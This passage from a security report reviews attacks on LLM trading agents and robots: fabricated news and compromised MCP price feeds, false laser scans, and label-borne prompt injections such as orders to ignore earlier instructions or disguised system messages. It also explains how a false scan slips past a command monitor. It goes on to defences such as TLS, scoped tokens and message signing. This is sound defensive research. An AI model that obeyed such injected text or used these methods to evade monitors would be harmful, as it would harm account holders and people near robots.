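Published attack success rates shouldn't lower the score, because an attacker on the path can try again with the next message. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 78% chance of working at least once in three independent attempts.

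A channel has the same level as its most serious message. The contractor's notices reach level 4 here, the same as the pressure check, although they are short and routine and would probably count as status updates in most software.

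## Judging the harm from falsified market and sensor feeds

The scale of consequence applies to one altered message at a time, but the pump's pressure topic delivers a new reading every few seconds, and an attacker who can alter one can usually alter the next. Trading agents and robots depend heavily on feeds like this, and researchers have attacked both, though mostly in simulation.

### What sets live feeds apart

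Unlike a pump manual, which will still be right next month, a pressure reading from a live feed may be useless after a minute, so there is little time to check it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, estimate that a news item gives a trader an advantage for seconds to minutes, while trading systems that make several model calls can take minutes to make one decision. A slow check may therefore delay a trade until the advantage is gone.

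The agent also acts on the feed repeatedly. One wrong order for a spare part is cheap to cancel, but canceling the same order placed every hour over a long weekend may not be.

What the agent does can change later readings. Suppose the agent adjusts a pump's speed to hold the pressure at 5 bar, and an attacker interferes in one of two ways:

- The attacker subtracts 1 bar from every reading. The agent reads 4, speeds up the pump and stops when it reads 5. The true pressure is now 6.
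- The attacker keeps resending an old reading of 4. The agent speeds up the pump, still reads 4, and speeds it up again. This continues until the pump reaches its limit or something breaks.

The error in the first case stays at 1 bar because the readings still respond to the pump. In the second case, the readings no longer respond to the pump, even though every message is genuine. When tracing the harm from a live feed, it therefore helps to ask what the agent would do if the value stopped changing.

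Many agents may read the same source. If the agents for six pumps subscribe to the same inlet-pressure topic, one false message could start all six at once, and the spare pump would offer no protection.

### TradeTrap: false news and false prices

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of trading agent by replaying real prices from 1 to 31 October for about 100 stocks in the Nasdaq-100. In the adaptive agent, the model chooses which tools to call. The procedural agent follows fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each agent started with $5,000. The simulation left out fees and the gap between the expected price and the price an order actually gets, and the agents' orders could not move the historical prices.

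In the first attack, the researchers replaced the news and social media posts about selected stocks with invented crises and breakthroughs, but did not change the prices. The table also includes a later attack on the agent's record of its own holdings.

| Agent and condition | Return over the month | Largest fall from a peak | Largest share in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no news | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39.2% |
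| Adaptive, true news | 11.6% | 4.7% | 79.7% |
| Adaptive, fake news | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77.1% |
| Procedural, no attack | 0.9% | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Procedural, fake news | 5.8% | 1.0% | 19.2% |
| Adaptive, holding always reported as zero | 9.8% | 3.1% | 63.1% |
| Procedural, holding always reported as positive | −61.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |

The adaptive agent made a profit of about $580 with true news and $263 with fake news, a drop of more than half. In both cases, it put more than three-quarters of its portfolio into one stock, so the risky concentration came from reading news, whether true or false.

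Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.8% return under fake news as close to normal, and conclude that its fixed stages partly protected it. But they give no unattacked run from the same experiment, and in their other experiments the unattacked agent returned only 0.9% or 1.0%. The runs may have differed in some other way, or the fake news may have happened to help. It is hard to tell with one figure per condition and a single month of trading.

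The second attack used a compromised MCP server that supplied prices and posts from the social networks X and Reddit. It worked normally until a chosen date, then returned false prices and false posts designed to support each other. The tool for placing trades still worked. The adaptive agent responded as follows:

1. On 22 October, the server reported Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, a fall of about 60% for each. The agent took this for a bargain and spent $1,900 of its $2,639 in cash on five Microsoft and nine Apple shares.
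2. On 23 October, the server reported the shares at $520.54 and $258.45. The agent sold them all and recorded a gain of about $3,029.
3. On 24 October, the agent believed that it still held the Apple shares, and did nothing.

The prices and the posts came through the same server, so comparing them could not reveal that either was false. Many brokerage customers may soon be in a similar position. Wang and Saxena note that the broker Robinhood now lets customers connect outside agents to their accounts through MCP.

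The paper gives no figure for the loss from this attack. The simulation recorded the trades at the false prices, so the gain was also fictitious. Based on the false drops of 61% and 60%, Microsoft and Apple were really trading at about $513 and $250, and the 14 shares would have cost about $4,800. An honest broker would not have sold them to an agent with $2,639 and no credit. False prices could still make an agent trade at the wrong time or in the wrong stock, but it would pay the true price.

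The confusion on the third day is also weak evidence. The researchers attribute it to the rapid price changes, but they describe only one such incident. Their summary of that day's input also mentions a partly retained holding, so the agent may have been repeating something it had read.

The largest loss came from false information about the agent's own account. The researchers changed the holdings that the agent read but left the true record intact. The adaptive agent always read that it held none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose only because prices happened to be rising. The procedural agent always read that it held some, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises, and the agent's $5,000 shrank to about $1,929.

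The agent's trades no longer changed the holding it saw, which is the same failure as the frozen pressure reading. The researchers altered the value inside the trading software, but a relay between the agent and its broker could return the same false value. Account balances need at least as much protection as prices.

### Fake News, Real Crashes: an attacker who can only post

Wang and Saxena studied an attacker who has no access to the feed and can only post text publicly, on sites such as X or an investor forum. The agent's news software collects the post along with the rest of its news. Their main agent called GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, once per decision. The agent read prices, technical indicators, its own position and the news, then chose to buy, sell or hold. The tests used real market data for 15 US stocks but placed no real orders.

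The researchers first recorded the agent's decision without the fake item. They then added it and counted a success if the action or the number of shares changed. When they repeated the decision 150 times without a fake item, it never changed, so random variation is unlikely to explain the results.

| Technique | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One concrete false event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
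| An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| The same conclusion credited to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators, with a request to decide on them alone | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has changed | 50.7% |
| All five techniques | 61.7% |
| For comparison: prompt injection | 13.8% |

The first five rows cover 3,750 runs and the last covers 3,000. A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have. Excluding those, the rate for prompt injections is 16.2%, still far below the rate for false information. The two categories overlap somewhat, because asking the agent to base its decision only on certain indicators is itself an instruction.

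Two texts of about 30 words each worked on all 15 stocks in every run. One reported that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. A filter for malicious instructions would not flag either text as unusual.

A second experiment, with 990 runs, varied the event:

| Type of faked event | Average success | Most successful event | Its success |
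|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 66.7% | Export-control rumour | 86.7% |
| Company leadership, insiders and short sellers | 64.4% | An insider buys shares | 77.8% |
| Corporate actions | 58.2% | Friendly takeover rumour | 77.8% |
| Market structure and options | 54.4% | Unusual buying of options that pay off if the price rises | 73.3% |
| Economy and geopolitics | 48.9% | Surprising inflation figures | 48.9% |
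| Earnings, analysts and operations | 45.6% | Earnings above expectations | 71.1% |
| General sentiment | 25.6% | Growing enthusiasm | 28.9% |

The categories are only a rough guide, since success within regulation and law ranged from 87% for the export-control rumour to 29% for a report of an investigation by the US markets regulator. Good news generally worked better than bad. Earnings above expectations changed 71% of decisions, compared with 22% for earnings below expectations. Most of the agents held no shares, so good news could make them buy, but bad news often didn't change their plan to do nothing.

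In the first experiment too, the attack's effect depended on what the agent was planning to do. An invented indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold but only 12% when it was about to buy. Success rates varied more between stocks, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, than between techniques. In the event experiment, 87% of the changed decisions matched the action the attacker wanted.

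The paper also reports that removing the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story cut its success from 100% to 0%. The test ran each story on one stock, five times per wording. Even if the runs were independent, zero successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%. The wording probably matters, but the test doesn't show that a plainer story would be harmless.

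Surrounding the fake item with up to 240 other headlines did not help, but none of those headlines contradicted it. Wang and Saxena leave the stronger test, which would include contradictory headlines, to future work.

Newer and larger models were less vulnerable, but not safe. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, which is itself more than a year old. The main tests marked the fake item as adversarial, which a real attacker would not do. In a separate test with 12 strong texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked item, but unmarked items placed among the headlines changed 46% of its decisions and 72% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's.

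Adding agents reduced the attack's success rate only in some arrangements. The rate fell from 75% to 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator, which then briefed the trader. It was still 74% when the analysts debated the news with each other, apparently because their agreement made the false story more convincing.

False news had a clearer effect on the agent's trades than on its returns, which also depended on how the market moved. In a two-month simulation with six stocks, the agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Each piece of false good news made it place $16,000 to $17,000 in the stock the attacker chose. A single fake item made little difference to the final balance. A long campaign of good news left the victims $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Without that stock, the average gain was $590. A campaign of bad news cost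 them $309 on average.

### Access to the feed and access to the public

Both studies used fake news, but their attackers were in different positions.

| | Someone who publishes a false story | Someone who controls the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An account on a site that the agent reads | A position on the data path, or a compromised server |
| Can falsify prices | No | Yes, if the feed carries them |
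| Can hide a denial | No | Yes, if it would arrive on that feed |
| Who sees the false story | Anyone, including the company concerned | Only the readers of that feed |
| Does end-to-end signing stop it? | No, because the story arrives as published | Yes, unless the attacker controls the signer |

TradeTrap's first attack belongs in the right-hand column even though the prices were true, because an attacker who can only post could not replace the genuine news. The compromised MCP server also belongs there because it could show an agent market data that nobody else saw, so outsiders would have no reason to object.

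Some attacks fall between the two. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. According to Wang and Saxena, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. The hackers had no access to any trader's feed, but they posted from an account that traders trusted, so a signature tied to that account would have been valid.

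A deployment needs separate defenses against tampering with the feed and against false stories published openly. Authentication and signing can keep strangers from altering the feed. Guarding against a false story requires comparing it with independent sources and limiting how much the agent may trade. The section on detecting false data covers these measures.

### When many agents read the same post

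The harm so far falls on one account. Wang and Saxena argue that the danger to the market could be greater, in four steps:

1. Many trading agents read the same public sources and use a small number of models.
2. A convincing false post therefore pushes many of them towards the same trade within seconds.
3. Human traders have often disagreed about news, so some would take the other side. If most traders are similar agents, fewer will.
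4. The orders move the price, and other automated traders take the movement for a real trend and follow it.

In a thinly traded stock, this could set off a chain reaction. The paper compares it with the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices. Late in the day, the same orders could distort the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings. The attacker would not have to place any of the orders.

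The evidence supports the second step best. The same 12 stories changed between 46% and 72% of decisions across four models from three companies. If 10,000 agents each had the $20,000 of buying power used in the tests and 60% of them reacted, they would place about $96 million in orders. That could overwhelm trading in a small company's shares, but would matter much less for a company the size of Apple.

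But those models all had the same prompt, market data and starting position. Real agents hold different shares and follow different strategies, and the paper's results show that these differences matter a great deal. In one test, agents that already owned the stock never changed their decision because they were already planning to sell it. The researchers don't know how many agents read any given source, and their simulation leaves out the effect of orders on prices. They present the market-wide consequences as inferences from their assumptions, not measurements.

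An attacker with access to a shared feed could cause the same problem more reliably. A false price in a data vendor's feed would reach every subscriber at once, and there would be no public post for anyone to deny.

### RIPA: false laser scans on a robot's network

On a robot, a false reading can lead directly to movement. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested this on a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2, a common framework for robot software. Programs in ROS 2, called nodes, exchange messages through channels called topics. In a default installation, any program that can reach the robot's internal network can publish to these topics. This is the shared-topic position from the mapping section.

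The robot steers with a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object in 360 directions. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker's node publishes false scans to the scanner's topic at 10 Hz, or ten times a second.
2. An ordinary node in the robot's middleware divides the circle into eight sectors and finds the shortest distance in each.
3. The same node turns the result into text that describes each sector as clear or close.
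4. The controller puts this text into the model's system prompt, and the model chooses to move forward, turn left or stop.
5. The controller converts that choice into a command for the wheels.

Part of the system prompt therefore comes from a topic that other programs can write to, although the attacker never touches the prompt itself.

| Scan | Distances published | The model's choice |
|---|---|---|
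| Baseline | 3.5 m in every direction | Move forward |
| Obstacle ahead | 0.3 m in front, 3.5 m elsewhere | Turn left, 30 of 30 runs |
| Surrounded | 0.3 m in every direction | Stop, 30 of 30 runs |
| Clear only ahead | 3.5 m in front, 0.3 m elsewhere | Stop, 30 of 30 runs |

All these runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable, so thirty repetitions of the same scan add little to the first few. Dorzhiev says complete success was to be expected, because the controller had no other source to compare the scan with. The result mainly shows that this design lacked such a check. The last row is more surprising, because the robot stopped even though the way ahead appeared clear.

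All three attacks fake obstacles, so the robot stops or turns when it doesn't need to. Hiding a real obstacle would usually be more dangerous. The study didn't test that as an attack, but in the baseline the model moved forward whenever the scan was clear. If an attacker removed a person from the scan, the robot would probably move forward with the person in front of it, unless it had a separate collision sensor.

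Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone who can publish false scans on such a network could also publish commands to the wheels directly, but says a false scan is harder to notice. A monitor that blocks commands not issued by the model would allow the model's response to a false scan, and the log would show a robot responding sensibly to an obstacle. The remedy for both attacks is to restrict who may publish to each topic, as the section on authentication describes.

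The study's larger experiment tested five models, with 100 runs per cell. It used text that a robot's camera might read from a label on a box, instead of scans. The robot's task was to go to zone A, and the attack succeeded if the robot went to zone B.

| Model | Order to ignore earlier instructions | Order disguised as a system message | Order wrapped in imitation formatting markers |
|---|---|---|---|
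| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n, about 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size made no consistent difference, although with so few models it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of training. The 61% for DeepSeek counts runs in which its service timed out as failed attacks. Timeouts made up 15% of the runs, so the attack succeeded in about 72% of the runs that produced an answer.

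These are prompt injections, so the rates don't show how readily each model would act on a false scan.

### How often the robot reads the false scan

Only the attacker's node published scans in these tests, because the simulated scanner was not publishing. On a working robot, true and false scans would arrive on the same topic.

Suppose the real scanner publishes at 5 Hz, the attacker publishes at 10 Hz, and the reader takes the latest message whenever it needs one. The two publishers aren't synchronised, so their relative timing is random.

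1. A true scan arrives every 200 milliseconds and a false one every 100.
2. Each true scan remains the latest until the next false one arrives. That takes between 0 and 100 milliseconds, or 50 on average.
3. The true scan is therefore the latest for 50 of every 200 milliseconds, or 25% of the time.
4. The reader gets the false scan the other 75% of the time.

If the attacker publishes at least as often as the sensor, the general formula is

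share of false readings = 1 − r / (2a)

where r is the real sensor's rate and a is the attacker's. At 50 Hz, the attacker's share would rise to 95%. Even at the sensor's own rate of 5 Hz, an attacker who times each false scan to follow a true one, as described in the mapping section, gets close to 100%. If the reader instead processes every message in turn, two-thirds of the messages are false at the original rates.

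Whether falsifying 75% of readings is enough depends on the attacker's goal. If the robot stops whenever a reading shows something close, a single false reading will stop it. To make the robot hit a real obstacle, the attacker has to falsify every reading that would reveal it. Over ten independent readings, the chance of that is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The plant's pressure topic needs the same kind of analysis, with the agent set to take the safer action when readings disagree.

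### Interception between a robot and its model

A robot may also send its sensor data to a model on a provider's servers, which gives an attacker another place to interfere. Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, demonstrated this with vacuum robots controlled by a language model. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, describe two versions of the attack:

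- On the way to the model, the attacker changes the robot's request or sensor data. The model then makes a reasonable decision about a false situation.
- On the way back, the attacker changes the command. In their example, the model tells the robot to stop cleaning, but the robot receives an order to continue.

Yang and colleagues add that the attacker could remove information about obstacles, falsify user feedback, or replace a safe response with an unsafe motor command. Replacing the response works the same way as the relay attacks that rewrote a coding agent's tool calls.

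An attacker can learn something useful without altering any data. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) lists reading the model's responses as a threat because they reveal the robot's next actions. In a warehouse or a home, that could include where the robot will be and when.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) classes the study as "system experiments", whereas the RIPA results come from a simulation. It uses a separate label, "real robot", for tests on physical machines. The study is therefore good evidence that altered messages can pass through such a system, but it doesn't measure how often a robot in someone's home would be exposed. The attacker would also need one of the TLS failures listed in the mapping section, or control of a relay.

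## Authenticating endpoints, sessions and publishers

Several of the attacks described so far worked without breaking any encryption, because nothing reliably checked who was at the other end. The Oat++ server accepted an attacker's requests under another client's session ID, Claude's bridge treated a different program as the browser extension, and the simulated robot accepted laser scans from any program on its network.

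These checks are best added in a fixed order. The runtime first authenticates the server, because otherwise it might send its credentials to an impostor. The server then authenticates the client and ties the session to that client. A broker can decide which clients may publish to a topic only after it knows who they are.

### The server and the client

When a TLS connection opens, the server presents a certificate that links its name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The client has to check that the proof is valid, that the certificate hasn't expired, that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, and that the name is the one it meant to reach. Most TLS libraries do all these checks by default.

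The main choice is which certificate authorities to trust. The contractor's MCP server will probably have a certificate from a public authority. For the plant's own services, the operator can run a private authority and configure the runtime to trust only that authority on those connections. The runtime will then reject any certificate wrongly issued for those services by a public authority.

The usual mistake is to disable certificate verification when a test server's self-signed certificate causes an error, then leave it disabled in production. The agent works normally, but it would also accept an impostor's certificate.

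With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The client never sends the key, so even an impostor server receives nothing it can reuse. This works well for machines run by one operator, such as the sensor service, the gateway and the runtime. However, someone must issue and renew a certificate for every machine, and an expired one will stop the agent. Tokens are usually easier for outside companies and large numbers of users.

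A server with mutual TLS can still let in the wrong client if it accepts every certificate from the company's authority. The display in the meeting room may also have such a certificate, so the pump service needs a list of the client names it will serve. If a gateway ends the mutual TLS connection and passes the client's name to the service in a header, a client that can reach the service directly can put any name in that header.

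### Tokens for one server and one device

MCP's authorization rules use OAuth, a family of standards in which an authorization server issues tokens that a client sends with its requests. These are ordinarily bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If the contractor's server received a token that the plant's work-order server also accepted, the contractor could place orders in the engineer's name.

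Limiting each token to one audience, the server that should receive it, prevents this:

1. The client names the intended server in a "resource" parameter when it requests authorization and again when it requests the token.
2. The authorization server records that audience in the token.
3. The receiving server rejects any token issued for a different audience.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the first and third steps. The second depends on the authorization server, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that some servers may not support it. Deployers should choose one that does.

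A common mistake is for a server to check a token's signature and expiry but not its audience. Another is to forward the client's token to the next service, which MCP forbids. The server must obtain a separate token for that service.

An audience limit doesn't stop a thief from using the token on the server it was issued for. Short lifetimes reduce the damage, and binding the token to a device goes further. One OAuth standard, DPoP, works like this:

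1. The device creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token.
2. For each request, the device signs a short proof that covers the method, the address, the time and a hash of the token.
3. The server checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token.

A related standard binds the token to the client's mutual TLS certificate. MCP lists bearer tokens among the standards it builds on but does not list either of these two, so a deployer has to ask for one specifically.

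The deployer also has to decide where to keep the private key. If it is in a file next to the token, a thief can take both. A security chip can keep the key from being copied, but malware on that machine could still use the chip to sign. In a case like ToolJack, the bridge would also have to use the key to choose which device receives each call.

### Local servers and the Origin header

A server that runs only on the engineer's machine may seem to need no authentication. However, a website can reach it through DNS rebinding:

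1. The engineer opens a page on the attacker's site.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that the site's name now points to 127.0.0.1, the engineer's own machine.
3. A script on the page sends a request to the same name. The browser treats this as the same site, so it delivers the request to the local MCP server and lets the script read the reply.

The request still carries the attacker's site name in its Origin header. Model Context Protocol requires servers to check this header and refuse the request with error 403 if the value is invalid. It also recommends that local servers accept connections only from their own machine. This keeps other computers out but doesn't stop DNS rebinding, because the browser is on the same machine.

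Developers can't assume that their software makes the check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026), MCP's Python kit left protection against DNS rebinding off by default for HTTP servers. RustSec's *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport* reports that the Rust kit did not check the Host header before version 1.4.0. Upgrading doesn't always help, because a new version may leave the checks off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* reports that version 1.28.1 of the Python kit added them to its WebSocket server but kept them off unless the developer supplied the settings. A quick test is to send the server one request with a false Origin and another with a false Host, and see whether it refuses both.

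The Origin check only works against requests from browsers. Other programs can omit the header or fake its value, so a local server that can do anything serious should also require a credential.

### Session IDs

Servers that use older versions of MCP may still assign session IDs. If the IDs are random, the chance that an attacker guesses one is approximately

P ≈ s × g × t / 2ᵇ

where s is the number of live sessions, g the number of guesses per second, t the time in seconds and b the number of random bits. With 10,000 sessions and a million guesses a second for a year, the numerator is 10⁴ × 10⁶ × 3.15 × 10⁷, or about 3.15 × 10¹⁷. For 128 bits, 2ᵇ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the chance of a hit is about 9 in 10²².

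| Random bits | Result of the same attack |
|---|---|
| 32 | A hit after about 0.4 seconds on average |
| 64 | A 1.7% chance of a hit in a year |
| 128 | A chance of about 9 in 10²² in a year |

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the IDs, which isn't true if the server reuses them. If an attacker has recorded 1,000 old IDs and the server gives one of them to the next client, trying the whole list takes a thousandth of a second at the same rate. Length is also a poor guide to how predictable an ID is. The memory addresses used as IDs in CVE-2025-6515 were predictable, though they may have looked long enough. Servers should generate each ID with at least 128 bits from a cryptographically secure random generator and never reuse it.

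Even a random session ID can leak through a log or a relay. The server should store each session under both its ID and the user's identity, which it takes from a verified token. An attacker who presents a stolen ID with their own token then finds no session. This doesn't help if the attacker has also stolen the user's token, which could happen at a relay that sees both.

### How MCP's authentication rules changed

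| Revision | Main changes to authentication |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Separate authorization servers, and tokens requested for a named server |
| 25 November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves, and a clearer rule on invalid Origin headers |
| 28 July 2026 | No session IDs, a check on who issued an authorization response, and client credentials tied to one issuer |

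*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) notes that the first version left authentication to each developer. The March 2025 revision added an authorization framework (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June revision moved responsibility for logging users in and issuing tokens from MCP servers to a dedicated authorization server (Parecki, 2025). It also required clients to name the target server, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

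Model Context Protocol records that the November 2025 revision of MCP recommended Client ID Metadata Documents, which make a client's ID a web address where the authorization server can read the client's details. In July 2026, MCP deprecated the older method, in which clients register themselves with each authorization server. The new method still can't prevent one program on a user's machine from impersonating another that uses a localhost address.

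The July revision also addressed mix-up attacks. A client may use several authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one could trick the client into handing over a code issued by another. A server can now identify itself in an "iss" field in its response, and the client must compare that value exactly with the issuer it expects. If the field is missing, the client must reject the response only if the server has advertised that it sends the field. Authorization servers aren't yet required to send it, so an audit should check that they do.

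Authorization remains optional in MCP, so a server can support the newest revision without authenticating anyone. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet in April 2026. That count doesn't show how many of them lacked authentication.

### What the stateless design leaves to developers

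A server that supports only the July 2026 revision should ignore any session ID it receives. Any copy of the server can handle any request, so each copy has to verify the token every time. Developers also take on several other duties:

- State handles: Model Context Protocol forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends random handles that expire, stored under the verified user's identity just like the session IDs above.
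- Long-running tasks: Model Context Protocol removed the command that lists tasks because a server can't safely limit the list to one client without sessions. A server should also check who owns a task before it returns results or accepts input.
- Headers: A server must reject a request if the tool named in the header differs from the one in the body. Older versions don't require this comparison, so a gateway that relies on the headers should turn away requests that use those versions.
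- Client names: Clients should state their name with each request, but they choose the name themselves. It is useful for finding faults but doesn't prove who sent the request.

Kale argues that a handle read through prompt injection becomes a valid credential. This is true if the server doesn't check who owns the handle, but a server that does check will reject a handle sent with another user's token. A server with no authorization is harder to secure because it has no verified user to tie the handle to, so its only barrier is a handle that can't be guessed.

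### How long older servers may remain

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets no date by which older servers must stop working. Its *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* requires at least twelve months' notice before a deprecated feature can be removed from the specification, though an active security risk can shorten this to ninety days. Software development kits may continue to support the feature after its removal.

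The official pages also give different timelines for removing the old HTTP+SSE transport. The Model Context Protocol release announcement gives it a year, whereas Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows removal three months after the proposal behind the new policy becomes final. Either way, a server already running on HTTP+SSE will keep running until its operator replaces it.

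Some clients and servers support both the new and the old arrangement. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) describes how such a client tries a modern request first and falls back to the old handshake if the server returns an error the client doesn't recognise as modern. The client may then fall back further, to HTTP+SSE. A relay could return such an error to bring session IDs back into use.

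A deployer can use the "server/discover" request to ask each server which protocol versions it supports, then try an old handshake to see whether the server still accepts it. If every server is up to date, the client should refuse to fall back to an older version. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions* shows that the official Ruby kit has a setting for this.

### Who may publish to a topic

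After authenticating a client, a broker still has to control what that client may publish. The pressure sensor should be able to write to the pump's pressure topic, and the maintenance agent should only be able to read it. ROS 2, the robot framework from the RIPA experiment, and Apache Kafka, a widely used message broker, can both enforce these permissions, but neither does so by default.

| | ROS 2 | Kafka |
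|---|---|---|
| Default | Any program that can reach the robot's network may publish and subscribe | Any client that can reach the broker may publish and subscribe |
| Where permissions are kept | A signed file for each group of nodes | Access control lists in the cluster |
| Main settings | ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE=true, ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY=Enforce and a path in ROS_SECURITY_KEYSTORE | An authorizer named in authorizer.class.name, with allow.everyone.if.no.acl.found left at false |
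| Test | Publish from a node without keys | Publish from an account without write permission |

In ROS 2, each secured group of nodes, called an enclave, has a key, a certificate and a file that lists the topics it may publish and subscribe to. The standard tool creates files that allow every topic, so the deployer has to narrow them. Unless the strategy setting is Enforce, a node that can't find its keys starts without security. If someone mistypes the path to the keys on every machine, the robot works as before but nothing is protected. Copying the whole key store to the robot is also a mistake, since it can include the private key that signs permissions.

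Kafka's access control lists define which account may perform which operation on which topic. A publisher needs Write permission on the topic, while a subscriber needs Read permission on the topic and usually on its consumer group, the set of clients that share the reading. These permissions give little protection unless the broker authenticates the accounts, and Kafka's default listener neither authenticates clients nor encrypts traffic. The deployer should therefore require mutual TLS or a login over TLS on every listener, including the internal one.

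An operator can verify the setup by listing the permissions with the kafka-acls tool and looking for wildcards that cover all accounts or topics. The operator can then try to publish as the agent, which should fail, and as the sensor, which should succeed. The review should include the administrators' accounts, because Kafka's "super users" bypass the access control lists.

Kafka doesn't record in a message which account published it. If two accounts are allowed to write to the pressure topic, the agent can't tell their readings apart unless the publishers sign them.

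### What an authenticated party can still do

None of these checks would stop the intruder in the pump's gateway, because the runtime identifies the gateway correctly and the gateway is allowed to handle the message. A relay that the user has chosen is also allowed to handle it.

A compromised source also passes these checks. If an attacker takes over the contractor's server, its certificate still proves that the data came from that server. The audience limit keeps the attacker from using the agent's token elsewhere, but not from inventing repairs in the service history. Dhamsania adds that a compromised server can put instructions in its results that affect the agent's later calls to other servers. Those servers then receive harmful requests from a correctly authenticated agent.

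Once someone discovers the compromise, authentication makes it easier to see whose access to withdraw. Kafka checks permissions on every write, so removing an account's permission stops its messages even on an open connection. After revoking a TLS certificate, the operator also has to close any open connections.

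## Signing messages and checking their order and freshness

If the sensor service signed its readings, the runtime could detect the change the intruder made in the pump's gateway. The signature has to cover each reading's source, its time, and the request it answers, as well as its value. If it covered only the word "true" or "false", the intruder could keep this morning's signed "true" and deliver it tonight.

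### Building a protected message

Suppose the runtime asks whether the pressure on pump 4 is clear.

1. The runtime adds a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once, and remembers the request.
2. The sensor service writes its answer as a set of fields: its own name, a hash of the request, a sequence number, the time and the payload.
3. The service converts the fields to a fixed byte form.
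4. It puts a label for the type of message in front of those bytes and signs the whole with its private key.
5. It sends the fields and the signature through the gateway.

Step 3 matters because programs can write the same JSON data in different ways. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for signing MCP messages, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as 1 and Python as 1.0. If the service signs one form and a gateway rewrites the message in the other, the signature check fails even though the value is the same. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) prevents this by prescribing one order for the fields, one format for each number and no extra whitespace. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a design for signing model responses, combines JCS with labels like the one in step 4.

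| Part | Example | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed byte form | Fields in JCS order | None by itself, but harmless reformatting no longer breaks the signature |
| Type label | "pressure-check-v1" | Passing off one type of signed message as another |
| Source | Sensor service, pump 4 | Passing off pump 2's genuine reading as pump 4's |
| Request answered | Hash of the request and its nonce | Delivering the answer to an earlier or different request |
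| Sequence number | 1841 | Dropping, repeating or reordering messages in a feed |
| Time | 09:30:05 | Delivering an old message, even to a receiver that has restarted and lost count |
| Payload | clear: false | Changing the value, because the signature covers it |
| Signature | 64 bytes | Changing any field, or inventing a message without the key |

The runtime rebuilds the signed bytes from what it received and verifies the signature with a public key it already holds for that source. It then compares the source, request, sequence number and time with the expected values, and gives the payload to the model only if they all match. Developers sometimes verify the signature but skip these comparisons, which lets a replayed message through.

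The request hash would stop the Oat++ attacker who asks for pump 2's reading and has it delivered to an agent waiting for pump 4's. The signature would be valid, but the hash would belong to a request the agent never sent. MCP's own request number can't replace the hash, because the request in Model Context Protocol's example of the July 2026 format is number 1, and another client's first request may well be number 1 too.

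Replay checks can fail when an attacker alters the signature on a copied message. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Sharif uses, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). For a public constant n, the pair (r, n − s) is also a valid signature on the same message. If a receiver detects repeats by storing whole messages, signatures included, a copy with n − s in place of s will look new. Sharif requires signers to use the smaller of s and n − s, and receivers to store the nonce instead of the message.

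### Order, gaps and silence

A feed has no request for each message, so the receiver has to rely more on the sequence number and time. If the last accepted message was number 1841, the receiver accepts 1842, rejects anything numbered 1841 or lower, and treats 1843 as a sign that a message is missing. MCP's main network transport no longer numbers its events, so the sender has to include the sequence number in the signed fields.

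The right response to a gap depends on the data. A new pressure reading replaces the previous one, so the agent can usually record the gap and continue. But if one of the contractor's notices is missing, the agent should hold the restart until it has that notice, because a missing "work started" changes what the agent may safely do.

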